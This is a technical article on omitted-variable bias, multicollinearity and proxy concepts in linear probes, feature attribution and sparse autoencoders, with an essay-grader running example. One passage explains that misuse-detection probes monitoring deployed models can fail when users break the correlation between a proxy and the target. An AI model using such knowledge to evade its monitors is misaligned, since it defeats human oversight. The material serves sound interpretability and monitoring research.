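# Proxy features and omitted-variable bias in probing and feature attribution

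## Background: probes, attribution, omitted variables and collinearity

Probing and feature attribution are two families of methods for finding what information a trained machine-learning model contains and what its outputs depend on. Researchers use them to test, for instance, whether a language model represents the truth of a statement, or whether a skin-cancer classifier depends on the lesion or on the ruler that doctors often photograph beside it. Both look for statistical associations in a set of examples, so they share a long-standing problem in statistics, which is that two things that tend to occur together are hard to tell apart. An analyst who tests for one concept may get a strong result because the model contains, or depends on, a different concept that often occurs with it.

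The *target concept*, T, is the concept that the analyst names and wants to find in the model. A *proxy*, P, is a different variable that is correlated with T and can stand in for it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a neural network that grades school essays rewards good argument (T). The network actually rewards length (P), but the better-argued essays in the sample are mostly longer, so an analyst who ignores length may wrongly conclude that the network rewards argument. Econometricians call this error omitted-variable bias, and they use the term multicollinearity when correlated variables are hard to separate. People often confuse the two problems, and a common remedy for multicollinearity causes omitted-variable bias.

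### What a probe and an attribution measure

A neural network turns its input into an output in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. If the layers of the essay grader are 768 numbers wide, every essay produces 768 activations at each layer, and none of them comes with a label. (Language models keep one such list for every word or piece of a word. Analysts often average the lists or take the last one.)

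A *linear probe* is a small model trained to predict a concept from another model's activations. Suppose that teachers have scored 2,000 essays for quality of argument. An analyst runs the essays through an essay-grading model, records the 768 activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them to the teachers' scores on 1,500 of the essays. The analyst then tests the weighted sum on the other 500. If it predicts their scores well, a simple readout can recover some information about argument quality from that layer. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the grading model's.

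Those 768 weights also define a *concept direction*, the direction in activation space in which the predicted score rises fastest. Another common way to find a concept direction is to subtract the average activations of the badly argued essays from those of the well-argued ones. For example, if each essay had only two activations, and the averages were (3, 1) for the well-argued essays and (1, 1) for the badly argued ones, the direction would be (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first activation.

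*Feature attribution* divides a model's output, or its accuracy over many cases, among its input features. Suppose a simpler grader with labelled inputs computes the grade as 2 × length + 1 × vocabulary, each measured in standard deviations from the average essay. An essay that is 1.5 standard deviations longer than average, with vocabulary half a standard deviation below average, gets 2.5 points more than the average grade, with +3.0 attributed to length and −0.5 to vocabulary. This division is mostly uncontroversial for such a simple formula. For a network with curved and interacting effects, the output can reasonably be divided in several ways, and the results can differ more when the features are correlated.

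### The running example

Suppose the grader's output, Y, equals P exactly. T and P are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The analyst has not thought of length and regresses Y on T alone. The least-squares coefficient minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. With one explanatory variable, it equals the covariance of Y and T divided by the variance of T, here 0.8/1 = 0.8. The R², the share of the output's variance that the regression accounts for, is 0.8² = 0.64, so argument quality appears to explain nearly two thirds of the variation in grades. If the analyst adds P to the regression, the coefficient on T falls to 0, the coefficient on P is 1, and R² is 1.

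A probe can go wrong in the same way, with the direction of prediction reversed. Suppose a layer of the grader holds P and no other information about the essay. The best linear estimate of T from that layer is 0.8 × P, and the probe for argument quality again reaches an R² of 0.64. If the analyst splits both variables at their midpoints to get yes-or-no labels, and the two follow a joint normal distribution, the probe classifies about 80% of essays correctly, which many people would consider respectable against 50% for guessing.

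### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that the output really depends on both variables:

Y = aT + cP + e

Here a and c are the effects that the analyst would like to know, and e is noise unrelated to T and P. Statisticians call the regression that includes both variables the long regression, and the one with T alone the short regression. Because T and P are correlated, P splits into a part that T predicts and a remainder, r, that is uncorrelated with T:

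P = dT + r

The number d is the slope from regressing P on T. Putting this expression in place of P gives

Y = aT + c(dT + r) + e = (a + cd)T + (cr + e)

Everything in the last bracket is uncorrelated with T, so least squares on T alone returns

short coefficient = a + c × d

The short-regression coefficient equals the true coefficient plus the omitted variable's effect times the slope of the omitted variable on the included one. That product, c × d, is the omitted-variable bias. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, counts this among the most insightful formulas in statistics, although its proof is simple. The formula also holds exactly for the fitted coefficients in any sample. For the essay grader, a is 0, c is 1 and d is 0.8, so the short-regression coefficient is 0.8 and all of it is bias.

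Omitting a variable causes bias only when that variable affects the output (c is not 0) and is correlated with the included variable in the data at hand (d is not 0). Leaving out length therefore causes no bias if length has no effect on the grade, or if the analyst has assembled a set of essays in which the long ones are argued no better than the short ones.

The bias has the same sign as the product cd. Suppose that spelling mistakes lower the grade and that well-argued essays contain fewer of them. Then c and d are both negative, so cd is positive, and a regression that omits spelling makes argument look more important than it is. If the grader instead penalised length and well-argued essays were longer, c and d would have opposite signs, and a regression that omits length would make argument look less important than it is.

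The bias can also hide an effect or reverse its sign. With a = 0.8 and c = −1, the short coefficient is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a concept with a large effect on the output seems to have none. With a = −0.3 and c = 1, the short coefficient is +0.5, so a concept that lowers the output appears to raise it. Ding treats such reversals as the continuous version of Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes sign once the analyst accounts for another variable. An analyst who worries only about false positives will miss both cases.

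Many target concepts are yes-or-no labels. For these, d is the difference between the two groups in the average of the omitted variable, after adjusting for the other variables in the regression, as Ding shows for a treatment group and a control group. Suppose essays labelled "well argued" average 600 words and the others 450, and the grader adds 0.01 points per word. A comparison that omits length will give an estimate of 1.5 points for good argument, even if good argument has no effect on the score. If several variables are omitted, each adds its own product to the bias, and large biases may cancel by luck.

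The figure of 0.8 is correct for predicting a grade from argument quality in essays like these, but it would be a mistake to read it as the change in grade that would follow if the argument improved and the length stayed the same. If better arguments themselves make essays longer, some of the 0.8 is a real effect of T that runs through P. This is one reason why choosing controls requires thinking about how the variables came to be correlated.

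### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

A theorem named after the economists Ragnar Frisch, Frederick Waugh and Michael Lovell explains why T's coefficient drops to 0 once P is in the regression. (The statistician Udny Yule had published a form of it in 1907, well before any of them.) In a regression with several explanatory variables, the coefficient of each one depends only on the part of it that the others do not predict. To get the coefficient of T, regress T on P and keep what is left over, then regress Y on that leftover part. In symbols, with k for the slope of T on P and U for the leftover part:

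U = T − kP

a = cov(Y, U) / var(U)

In the running example k is 0.8, so U = T − 0.8P, with a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Its covariance with the output is cov(P, T) − 0.8 × var(P) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so T's coefficient in the long regression is 0/0.36 = 0. For P, the same steps use P − 0.8T, whose covariance with the output is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the coefficient is 0.36/0.36 = 1. In the essay example, T's coefficient of 0 means that grades do not differ between essays that are better argued than their length predicts and essays that are worse argued than it predicts.

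If T and P are uncorrelated, U is just T, and the long and short regressions give T the same coefficient. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that P must be removed from T, but removing it from Y as well doesn't change the coefficient. The theorem is pure linear algebra, as *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses, so it needs no assumptions about how the data arose and can't show that P was the right variable to include, or the only one.

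The order of the steps matters when correcting a deep neural network for an omitted variable. Some methods first fit a model without the variable and then subtract from its predictions whatever that variable can predict. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that this procedure, called orthogonalisation, leaves a bias that grows with the strength of the omitted variable's effect, even though the corrected predictions are uncorrelated with that variable.

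The essay grader provides a linear version. The short regression predicts 0.8T. The part of this that P can predict is 0.64P, and subtracting it leaves 0.8T − 0.64P, which equals 0.8U. This remainder is uncorrelated with P, but the coefficient on T in the regression is still the false 0.8. Removing P from T before the fit would have given a coefficient of 0. Checking that a model's predictions are uncorrelated with a suspected proxy therefore cannot rule out omitted-variable bias.

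### Multicollinearity and the variance inflation factor

The long regression estimates T's coefficient from only the 36% of T's variance that P does not explain, and this share shrinks as the correlation between T and P rises. *Multicollinearity* is near-linear dependence among explanatory variables, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Voss (2004), in *Multicollinearity*, illustrates it with an engineering firm that faces two lawsuits, one over pay discrimination by race and one over pay discrimination by sex. An analyst draws a sample of engineers that happens to contain only white men and black women. The two groups' average pay may differ greatly, but the sample cannot show how much of the gap is due to race and how much to sex. If one black man is added to the sample, the regression can separate the two effects, but the result depends entirely on his salary. If he earns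 what the white men earn, the regression attributes the whole gap to sex discrimination, and if he earns what the black women earn, it attributes the whole gap to race discrimination.

The formula for the uncertainty of a coefficient makes this exact. For T it is, in a sample of any size worth having,

variance of the coefficient ≈ s² / (n × var(T)) × 1 / (1 − R²)

where s² is the variance of the noise that remains after the full regression and n is the number of cases. The R² here comes from regressing T on the other explanatory variables, and has nothing to do with how well they predict the output. The last factor, 1/(1 − R²), is the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF. It equals 1 when the other variables predict nothing of T, and it has no upper limit. Its square root is the factor by which the standard error grows.

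| Correlation of T and P | R² of T on P | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50 | 7.1 |

Researchers disagree about how high a VIF must be to cause concern. Allison (2012), in *When Can You Safely Ignore Multicollinearity?*, becomes concerned above 2.5, whereas Komlos (2019), in *Multicollinearity in the Presence of Errors-in-Variables*, treats values below 5 as normal and values above 10 as extreme. The running example's VIF of 2.8 would concern Allison but not Komlos. These thresholds are conventions. The standard error depends just as much on the noise and the number of cases, so a VIF alone cannot show whether an estimate is precise enough.

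With more than two variables, pairwise correlations can fail to reveal collinearity. A concept that is the exact sum of four uncorrelated concepts of equal variance has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of them. Yet the four together predict it perfectly, so its VIF is infinite.

A high VIF also matters only for the variables that have it. Allison gives an example from a study of graduation rates at American colleges, which examined the effect of a college being public or private. Two of the controls, average SAT and ACT scores, correlated above 0.9, so their VIFs were at least 5.26. The VIF of the public–private indicator was only 1.04. The regression could not separate the effects of SAT and ACT scores well, but the study needed the scores only as controls, and together they served that purpose. Similarly, an analyst studying a model can include several overlapping proxies with little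 loss of precision in the target's estimate, as long as they overlap with one another and not with the target.

### Imprecise estimates and wrong ones

In the running example as it stands, collinearity does not make the estimates less precise. P accounts for the output exactly, so s² is 0, and inflating a variance of 0 leaves it at 0. Collinearity does reduce precision once random noise with a variance of 1 is added to the output, though the true coefficient of T is still 0. For this noisy version, the table gives the value around which each estimate centres and the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

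| Number of essays | T alone | T with P included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 ± 0.23 | 0.00 ± 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |

The short regression has the narrower interval at both sample sizes, but neither interval contains the true value. Its estimate is biased by the omitted variable, so adding essays only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Multicollinearity makes the long regression's intervals wider, but they contain the true value, and adding essays narrows them.

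Dropping a variable because its VIF is high therefore replaces an imprecise estimate with a biased one. Voss finds it odd that practitioners worry when a control is correlated with the variable of interest, since that correlation is the reason for including the control. In such cases, Voss writes, multicollinearity is "the solution to a problem, not the problem itself". *Dropping Highly Collinear Variables from a Model* concludes that a variable should usually stay in the model if removing it substantially changes the results for the variable of interest, a rule that follows from the omitted-variable formula.

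Some researchers drop variables and defend doing so. *When suppressor effects may reflect multicollinearity artifacts* examines clay pigeon shooting and the ability to track several moving objects at once. Participants' age and years of training were so correlated that the VIF exceeded 10. Training alone had a correlation of +0.65 with shooting scores, but its coefficient was −2.12 in a regression that also included age. The study treats the change of sign as one of several indications that collinearity had distorted the estimate, and favors the regression without training. But the change of sign is weak evidence of distortion, because the omitted-variable formula gives the same pattern when the simple correlation is the misleading figure, as in the earlier case where a true effect of −0.3 appeared as +0.5.

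Collinear estimates can look strange. *Multicollinearity*, a teaching handout from the University of Notre Dame, gives an example with two explanatory variables that correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.24 and 0.25 with the outcome. Neither coefficient is statistically significant, although the two variables are jointly significant. The standardised coefficients are about 0.03 and 0.23. A difference of 0.01 between the variables' correlations with the outcome, which could easily be chance in a small sample, has become a difference of 0.2 between their coefficients. Someone who ranked concepts by such coefficients would have no real evidence for calling the second variable important and the first negligible.

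### Whether collinearity is only a shortage of data

The econometrician Arthur Goldberger thought that textbooks made far too much of multicollinearity. Giles (2011) reprints a parody from Goldberger's 1991 textbook, which suggests that small samples get less attention only because they lack "an exotic polysyllabic name". Goldberger names the problem "micronumerosity" and treats it as textbooks treat multicollinearity, describing its exact form (a sample of zero), its near form, its consequences and tests for it. The serious point is that collinear data, like small samples, contain little information about the question. The estimates should therefore be uncertain, and the remedy is more information.

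The VIF is also the factor by which a sample must grow to make up for the correlation. If 100 essays would suffice with T and P uncorrelated, the analyst needs about 280 at a correlation of 0.8, about 1,030 at 0.95 and about 5,000 at 0.99. The most useful cases to add are those where one variable is high and the other is low, such as short essays with good arguments and long ones with bad arguments. Such cases are scarce and expensive in many other fields, but someone who studies a language model can often write them.

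Winship and Western (2016) argue that this account is only partly correct. Regression assumes that the explanatory variables are uncorrelated with the error term, the part of the output that the regression leaves unexplained. In practice, this assumption is never exactly true. They argue that near collinearity also makes estimates more sensitive to small violations of the assumption, so a slight misspecification can change the coefficients a great deal.

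Suppose a regression has two variables, T and P, and a small omitted influence gives the error term a covariance of 0.05 with T and none with P. If T and P are uncorrelated, T's coefficient is off by 0.05, which hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.8 it is off by 0.14, at 0.95 by 0.51 and at 0.99 by 2.5. The bias in T's coefficient is 0.05 times the VIF, and at high correlations P's coefficient is off by almost as much in the opposite direction. This bias does not depend on sample size, so Goldberger's remedy of collecting more data reduces the random error but not the bias, unless the new data also lower the correlation between T and P.

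Similarly, according to a reply to a reader's comment under Allison's post on Statistical Horizons, collinearity is no problem in a very large sample if the model is correctly specified, but it makes the estimates very sensitive to minor changes in specification. Winship and Western propose a Bayesian estimator in which the analyst states in advance how large the correlation between the explanatory variables and the error might plausibly be. The resulting intervals allow for that uncertainty as well as for sampling error.

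Komlos describes a case where this seems to have happened. The economists Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz studied the heights of Union Army soldiers using a regression with 24 extra terms that let the trend in height differ by year of enlistment. Those terms raised the average VIF of the enlistment-year variables from 1.6 to about 28. The average coefficient on those variables went from −0.39 inches to −1.17 in a sample of 7,458 men and −1.81 in a subset of 3,245, while the extra terms had large coefficients of the opposite sign that nearly cancelled the change.

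The extra terms were jointly significant only in the smaller sample, the reverse of what one would expect. That sample used ages recorded decades after the war, when the men applied for pensions. When Komlos put the ages from enlistment into the same records, the terms were no longer significant (p = 0.8). Voss's statement that collinearity does not lead to falsely confident conclusions is true under the standard assumptions, but the soldiers' misreported ages violated them. The effect was much weaker in another test, in which Komlos used the full sample and put in pension ages for the men who had them. In that test, 6 in 100 runs were significant, compared with the 5 expected by chance.

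Measurement error is common in work on models too, where the values for P often come from annotators or another classifier. Suppose the analyst does include P (length) in the regression, but measures it with random error whose variance is a tenth of P's own. The output still equals the true P. If T and the true P have a correlation of 0.8, T gets a coefficient of 0.17 instead of 0. T's coefficient rises to 0.48 at a correlation of 0.95 and to 0.83 at 0.99, where the mismeasured P gets 0.17.

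## Deciding what is claimed: decodable, encoded or used

A probe for argument quality reaches an R² of 0.64 on a layer of the essay grader that holds only length. The number is correct, but whether the analyst has made a mistake depends on what he or she claims from it.

### Three claims and what would refute them

Argument quality is *decodable* from a layer if a trained readout can predict it from that layer's activations. It is *encoded* if it contributes to those activations beyond what correlated concepts explain. It is *used* if changing it alone changes the grade. The three graders below differ in which of these conditions they meet.

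| What the layer holds | What the grade depends on | Argument decodable? | Encoded? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length | Yes (R² = 0.64) | No | No |
| Length and argument | Length | Yes (R² = 1) | Yes | No |
| Length and argument | Both | Yes (R² = 1) | Yes | Yes |

The claim that argument is decodable fails if the readout does no better than guessing on new essays. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes decodability as a coarse, correlational claim and adds that low accuracy may only mean the probe is too simple. A failed linear probe therefore refutes only the claim that a linear readout can find the concept.

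To test whether argument is encoded, the analyst reverses the direction of prediction, predicting the activations from length alone and then from length and argument together. If adding argument does not improve the predictions on new essays, the claim fails, at least for effects that the regression can represent. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical category. A probe may classify words as nouns or verbs quite accurately only because the layer holds the identity of each word, and many words nearly always belong to the same category. The result of the test depends on which concepts are in the regression. An analyst who left out length would find that argument predicts the first grader's activations very well, and would wrongly call it encoded.

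Suppose someone makes the argument worse and keeps everything else the same, including the length. If the grade doesn't change, the claim that the model uses the quality of the argument fails. Neither kind of regression can show whether the model uses it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is observational and cannot establish what role a concept has in the model's computations.

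A probe's weights are also poor evidence about which activations carry a concept. Suppose one activation equals argument quality plus some noise, and a second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers argument quality exactly. The second activation gets a large weight, and accuracy drops without it, although it is unrelated to argument quality. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, show more generally for brain recordings that a feature that matters to a decoder need not be an effect of the stimulus, and that an effect of the stimulus may be of no use to the decoder. Predicting the recordings from the stimulus avoids both errors if the experimenter assigns the stimuli at random, but it does not show how the brain activity affects behaviour.

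### Decodable but not used

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) was an early demonstration that probes can decode properties a model's task does not require. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Representing tense does not help a model trained on these pairs, because tense never varies. They trained comparison models of the same kind on an equally large sample of the full collection. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense using each model's representations of new sentences, and repeated the experiment for the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

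The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the four architectures, a recurrent network. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points in any of the architectures. Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the recurrent network from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But this lower accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

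They also built an artificial task in which the model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although less well in smaller models.

In these experiments, a probe's accuracy at predicting tense was nearly the same whether or not the model could have benefited from tense, so the accuracy is not evidence about whether a model uses it. The experiments leave open whether ordinary models use tense. The models were small and are now old, but newer work that changes the activations directly supports the same conclusion about probe accuracy.

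Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into thousands of candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and measured the effects on the other half, the gap between the first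 two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features that ranked high only on the probe list therefore had some effect on the answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

A model can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects, then copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet copying a single object's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2. An analyst who relied on the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layers. The study used one small model and 20 pairs of images, so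 it shows that such mismatches occur, but not how common they are.

### Two places where a proxy can enter

A probe or attribution may credit the wrong concept because the model learned a proxy during training. Alternatively, the model may be sound, and the analysis may pick up a correlation in the *auditing dataset*, the labelled data the analyst uses to interpret the trained model.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, deliberately created the second case. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a particular artefact, a microscope lens that they could insert artificially. They then audited it on nine sets of images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact, because its training images did not contain it. Yet the importance that a linear probe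 assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all tested concepts. The artefact was the target concept, and melanoma, which the classifier does detect, was the proxy.

Rane and colleagues also trained classifiers on images in which the artefact accompanied melanoma, and these learned to rely on it. A probe may flag the artefact in both kinds of classifier, but the remedies differ. For the clean classifier, the analyst needs a better auditing dataset or a better method, and retraining would not help. The other classifier will make mistakes on melanomas without the artefact, and better auditing will not fix this. The running example contains both faults, since the essay grader learned to reward length and the analyst then attributed its scores to argument.

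### When the model has learned the proxy

A model can learn a proxy for something not in its input. Suppose a network learns to predict teachers' grades from the text of essays. The teachers add half a point for each standard deviation of argument quality and another half point for each standard deviation of the pupil's reputation. Reputation is not in the text, but it correlates at 0.8 with argument quality.

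*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* derives what such a network learns. Write X for the input, Z for the missing covariate, f(X) for the true effect of the input and g(Z) for the effect of the covariate. If the two effects simply add up, then a network trained on X alone learns

f(X) + E[g(Z) | X]

The second term is the average effect of the covariate among cases with that input. A network that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for each input. Since f(X) is constant among cases with the same X, the average of f(X) + g(Z) over those cases is f(X) plus the average of g(Z). In the example, the network learns 0.5T + 0.5 × 0.8T = 0.9T, so it gives argument almost twice as much weight as the teachers do. This extends the omitted-variable formula from slopes to curves. The paper's example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Men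 misuse alcohol more often, partly for social reasons, and sex can be inferred from a scan, so the network assigns a higher risk to any brain that looks male.

Many methods are meant to correct this by making the predictions uncorrelated with the covariate. Doing so after training leaves the bias in place, as in the earlier essay grader example.

The paper proves that imposing the condition during training also gives a wrong estimate whenever the covariate predicts part of the input's true effect. In the example, the network's only input is argument quality, and every nonzero multiple of it is correlated with reputation. The network can therefore meet the condition only by predicting the same grade for everyone, which removes the real effect of 0.5 along with the bias.

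Decorrelation can therefore remove too much as well as too little. For example, age may change the brain in ways that raise the risk of a disease. A doctor would want the prediction to use those changes, though someone concerned with fairness might not.

The proposed remedy is to include the covariate in the model. A network's last layer is usually a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. The researchers train the network as usual, freeze everything before the last layer, and refit the weighted sum with the covariate as an extra term. Econometricians call this the long regression, and in the example it gives the correct weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The refit has to use different cases from those that trained the earlier layers, or the estimates are biased. To avoid wasting data, the researchers use cross-fitting, which means they split the sample, swap the parts' roles and average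 the results. They do not recommend training the network and the covariate's weight together, because a large network can reproduce the covariate's effect on any finite sample, and the training error then can't show how much of the effect to attribute to the covariate.

They tested this on simulated images for which they knew the true effect, with up to 25,600 training images. Without the covariate, the bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and it was larger when the covariate mattered more. With the covariate in the last layer, the bias shrank towards zero however strong the covariate's effect was. The estimates converged more slowly when the image revealed more about the covariate, and did not converge when the image revealed it completely. For the essay grader, this means the refit could separate argument from reputation but not from length, because a text always reveals its own length.

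In an experiment on real brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the researchers resampled the data so that age was strongly associated with heavy drinking in the training data but not in the test data. The AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random heavy drinker above a random other person, was about 0.70 for a network trained on age-balanced data and 0.62 for one trained on the confounded data. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only when the refit used separate cases. The researchers knew which variable to control for because they had created the confounding themselves. The method can't correct for a covariate that nobody measured. If the measurements are noisy, it corrects only part of the bias, and more data does not help.

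### When a proxy is good enough

The network's weight of 0.9 on argument does not match how the teachers grade, but the network predicts their grades as well as possible from the text alone. For someone who only wants predictions, the proxy does no harm as long as it stays correlated with the target.

This applies to a *monitor*, a probe that watches a deployed model's activations and flags, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. Developers like such probes because they need little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that they reuse activations the model computes anyway, whereas the alternative is to have a second language model read the whole text. If a probe for malicious requests really responds to technical vocabulary, it may still catch most malicious requests.

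However, the correlation has to hold in deployment, and accuracy on held-out data from the same source cannot establish that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) separately considers whether the cases used to set the alarm threshold come from the same distribution as those the monitor will be used on. The argument-quality probe that relies on length classifies about 80% of essays correctly when length and quality have a correlation of 0.8. If pupils find out and start padding their essays, and the correlation drops to 0.2, accuracy falls to about 56%. A misuse monitor is used on people with a strong motive to break the correlation, so a proxy is riskier there than where nobody is trying to defeat it.

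An explanation needs more than a lasting correlation. "The grader rewards good argument" implies that a pupil who improves the argument without changing the length will get a better grade. This is false for the grader that rewards only length, even if argument and length stay correlated at 0.8 forever.

Correcting a model's behaviour by changing its activations along a probe's direction also relies on a causal claim. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds little evidence for that claim in the case of hallucinations, because researchers usually report detection and correction separately, and often on different models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested both in the same models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632, clearly better than chance, and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced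 the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a usable threshold, but the results show that a statistically significant probe can find a direction whose removal has no effect on behaviour.

### Whether the concept is the analyst's own invention

So far, this section has treated argument quality and length as separate variables. Some interpretability researchers object that the analyst made up the concepts in such claims. Causal methods need a list of variables but neither supply nor check it. A "truthful" statement, for instance, may be one that is true, one that most people believe or one that the speaker believes, and a model might use only one of these. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask whether obesity shortens life, since losing weight through exercise and losing it through illness have different effects. On this view, the analyst also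 chooses where to draw the line between the target concept and its proxy. If the teachers' rubric gives marks for developing each point fully, some of what the analyst called length becomes part of argument quality.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of research that measures social concepts from text. This research often takes a geometric quantity, such as the angle between two document vectors, and renames it "novelty" or "bias". Suppose each vector has a part of length 1 for the paper's idea and a part of length 3 for its topic. Two papers with the same topic and unrelated ideas then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, where 1 means identical, so neither counts as very novel by this measure.

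They also argue that training on unlabelled text can't separate a concept from everything else. If argument and length were uncorrelated and normally distributed, their sum and difference, suitably scaled, would be too. A model that generates texts from the sum and difference can produce exactly the same texts as one that generates them from argument and length, so the texts alone give no reason to prefer either pair. This result doesn't apply directly to probes, which learn from labels, but it means the labels have to define the concept. If the labellers rate longer texts more highly, the probe will too.

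Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose such measures. Eleven had solid evidence that their measure was stable, but none had fully shown that it was distinct from nuisance variables such as topic and style. Li and colleagues argue that a good correlation with human labels is not enough, because a third variable can produce the whole correlation. For example, a toxicity classifier may agree with human raters because both wrongly flag African American English.

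Their own worked example shows how hard it is to tell a nuisance feature from part of the concept itself. They built a score for gratitude in online comments and found that topic and style features predicted 78% of its variance, which is a warning sign by their standards. But those features alone also predicted the human labels for gratitude with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to 0.983. The topic features come from word frequencies, so they presumably register "thanks" and "thank you". Those words are hard to call a nuisance, since people usually use them to express gratitude.

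The analyst must first choose the variables, and no statistical method can make that choice. Once the analyst has fixed a definition, it is a matter of fact whether the output changes when that variable changes and the named proxies do not. Two analysts with different rubrics may get different answers and both be right, because they asked different questions. They should each report their rubric, their labelled examples and the proxies they held fixed.

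Some definitions are also better than others. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) discusses this problem for economists, who can now ask an AI model for any number of plausible rubrics for a concept like policy uncertainty. It borrows an old idea from psychology and recommends stating in advance what the concept should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the same standard to probes for language models.

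This reply works only if the target can vary without the proxy, at least in principle. Gratitude can vary without the word "thanks", since "You saved my week" is grateful without using the word, and a sarcastic "thanks a lot" uses it without gratitude. If the analyst cannot describe any essay that is better argued than another without being longer, the claim that the grader uses argument and not length has no clear meaning, and the analyst needs to fix the definition before working on the model.

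## Screening for variables correlated with the target concept

After defining what counts as good argument, the analyst looks for other variables that could have produced the same result. The analyst lists candidate proxies, removes those that would be harmful as controls, and decides which of the rest to include in the regression.

### Drawing up the list

Most proxies come from the way somebody made the dataset, so the list can start from a few questions about that.

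1. How did the labels arise? If teachers scored the essays, anything that may have swayed them belongs on the list, such as spelling, length or the pupil's reputation.
2. Where did the cases come from? If the well-argued essays are model answers from a textbook and the others come from a classroom, the two groups also differ in topic, formatting and the writers' age.
3. What can a model read off the text cheaply? Length, punctuation and rare words correlate with many concepts.
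4. Which neighbouring concepts would a sceptic name? For truth, one of them is popular belief.
5. Which cases does the probe get wrong? Badly argued essays with high probe scores may have something in common.

In the running example, asking the last question would quickly reveal the proxy. The probe's score is 0.8 × P, so every badly argued essay with a high score is long.

### Candidates from a sparse autoencoder

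A handwritten list contains only the variables the analyst thought of. A sparse autoencoder can add candidates that nobody has labelled, because it gives each essay a value on thousands of learned features. The analyst looks for features that correlate with argument quality and reads the essays on which each is strongest. If a feature is strongest on long essays, the analyst adds length to the list. The analyst should then measure length by counting words, not by using the feature, because controlling for a noisy measure of a proxy removes only part of the bias.

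Autoencoder features are often mixtures. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with room for only one feature on artificial activations built from two. When the two occurred independently, the autoencoder learned the first without any of the second. When the second occurred in a fifth of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the learned feature also contained some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first. When the second was less likely to occur with the first than without it, the learned feature contained a negative amount of the second.

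The cause is the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. Reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. This closely resembles omitted-variable bias, because the autoencoder has no latent for the second feature, and the latent for the first absorbs the part of the second that the first predicts, with the sign of their correlation. When the autoencoder had room for both, it separated features that were merely correlated.

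Chanin and colleagues then measured the effect in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. They added 64 features to a trained autoencoder, continued training it and checked how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. The mixing was much worse in autoencoders with 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

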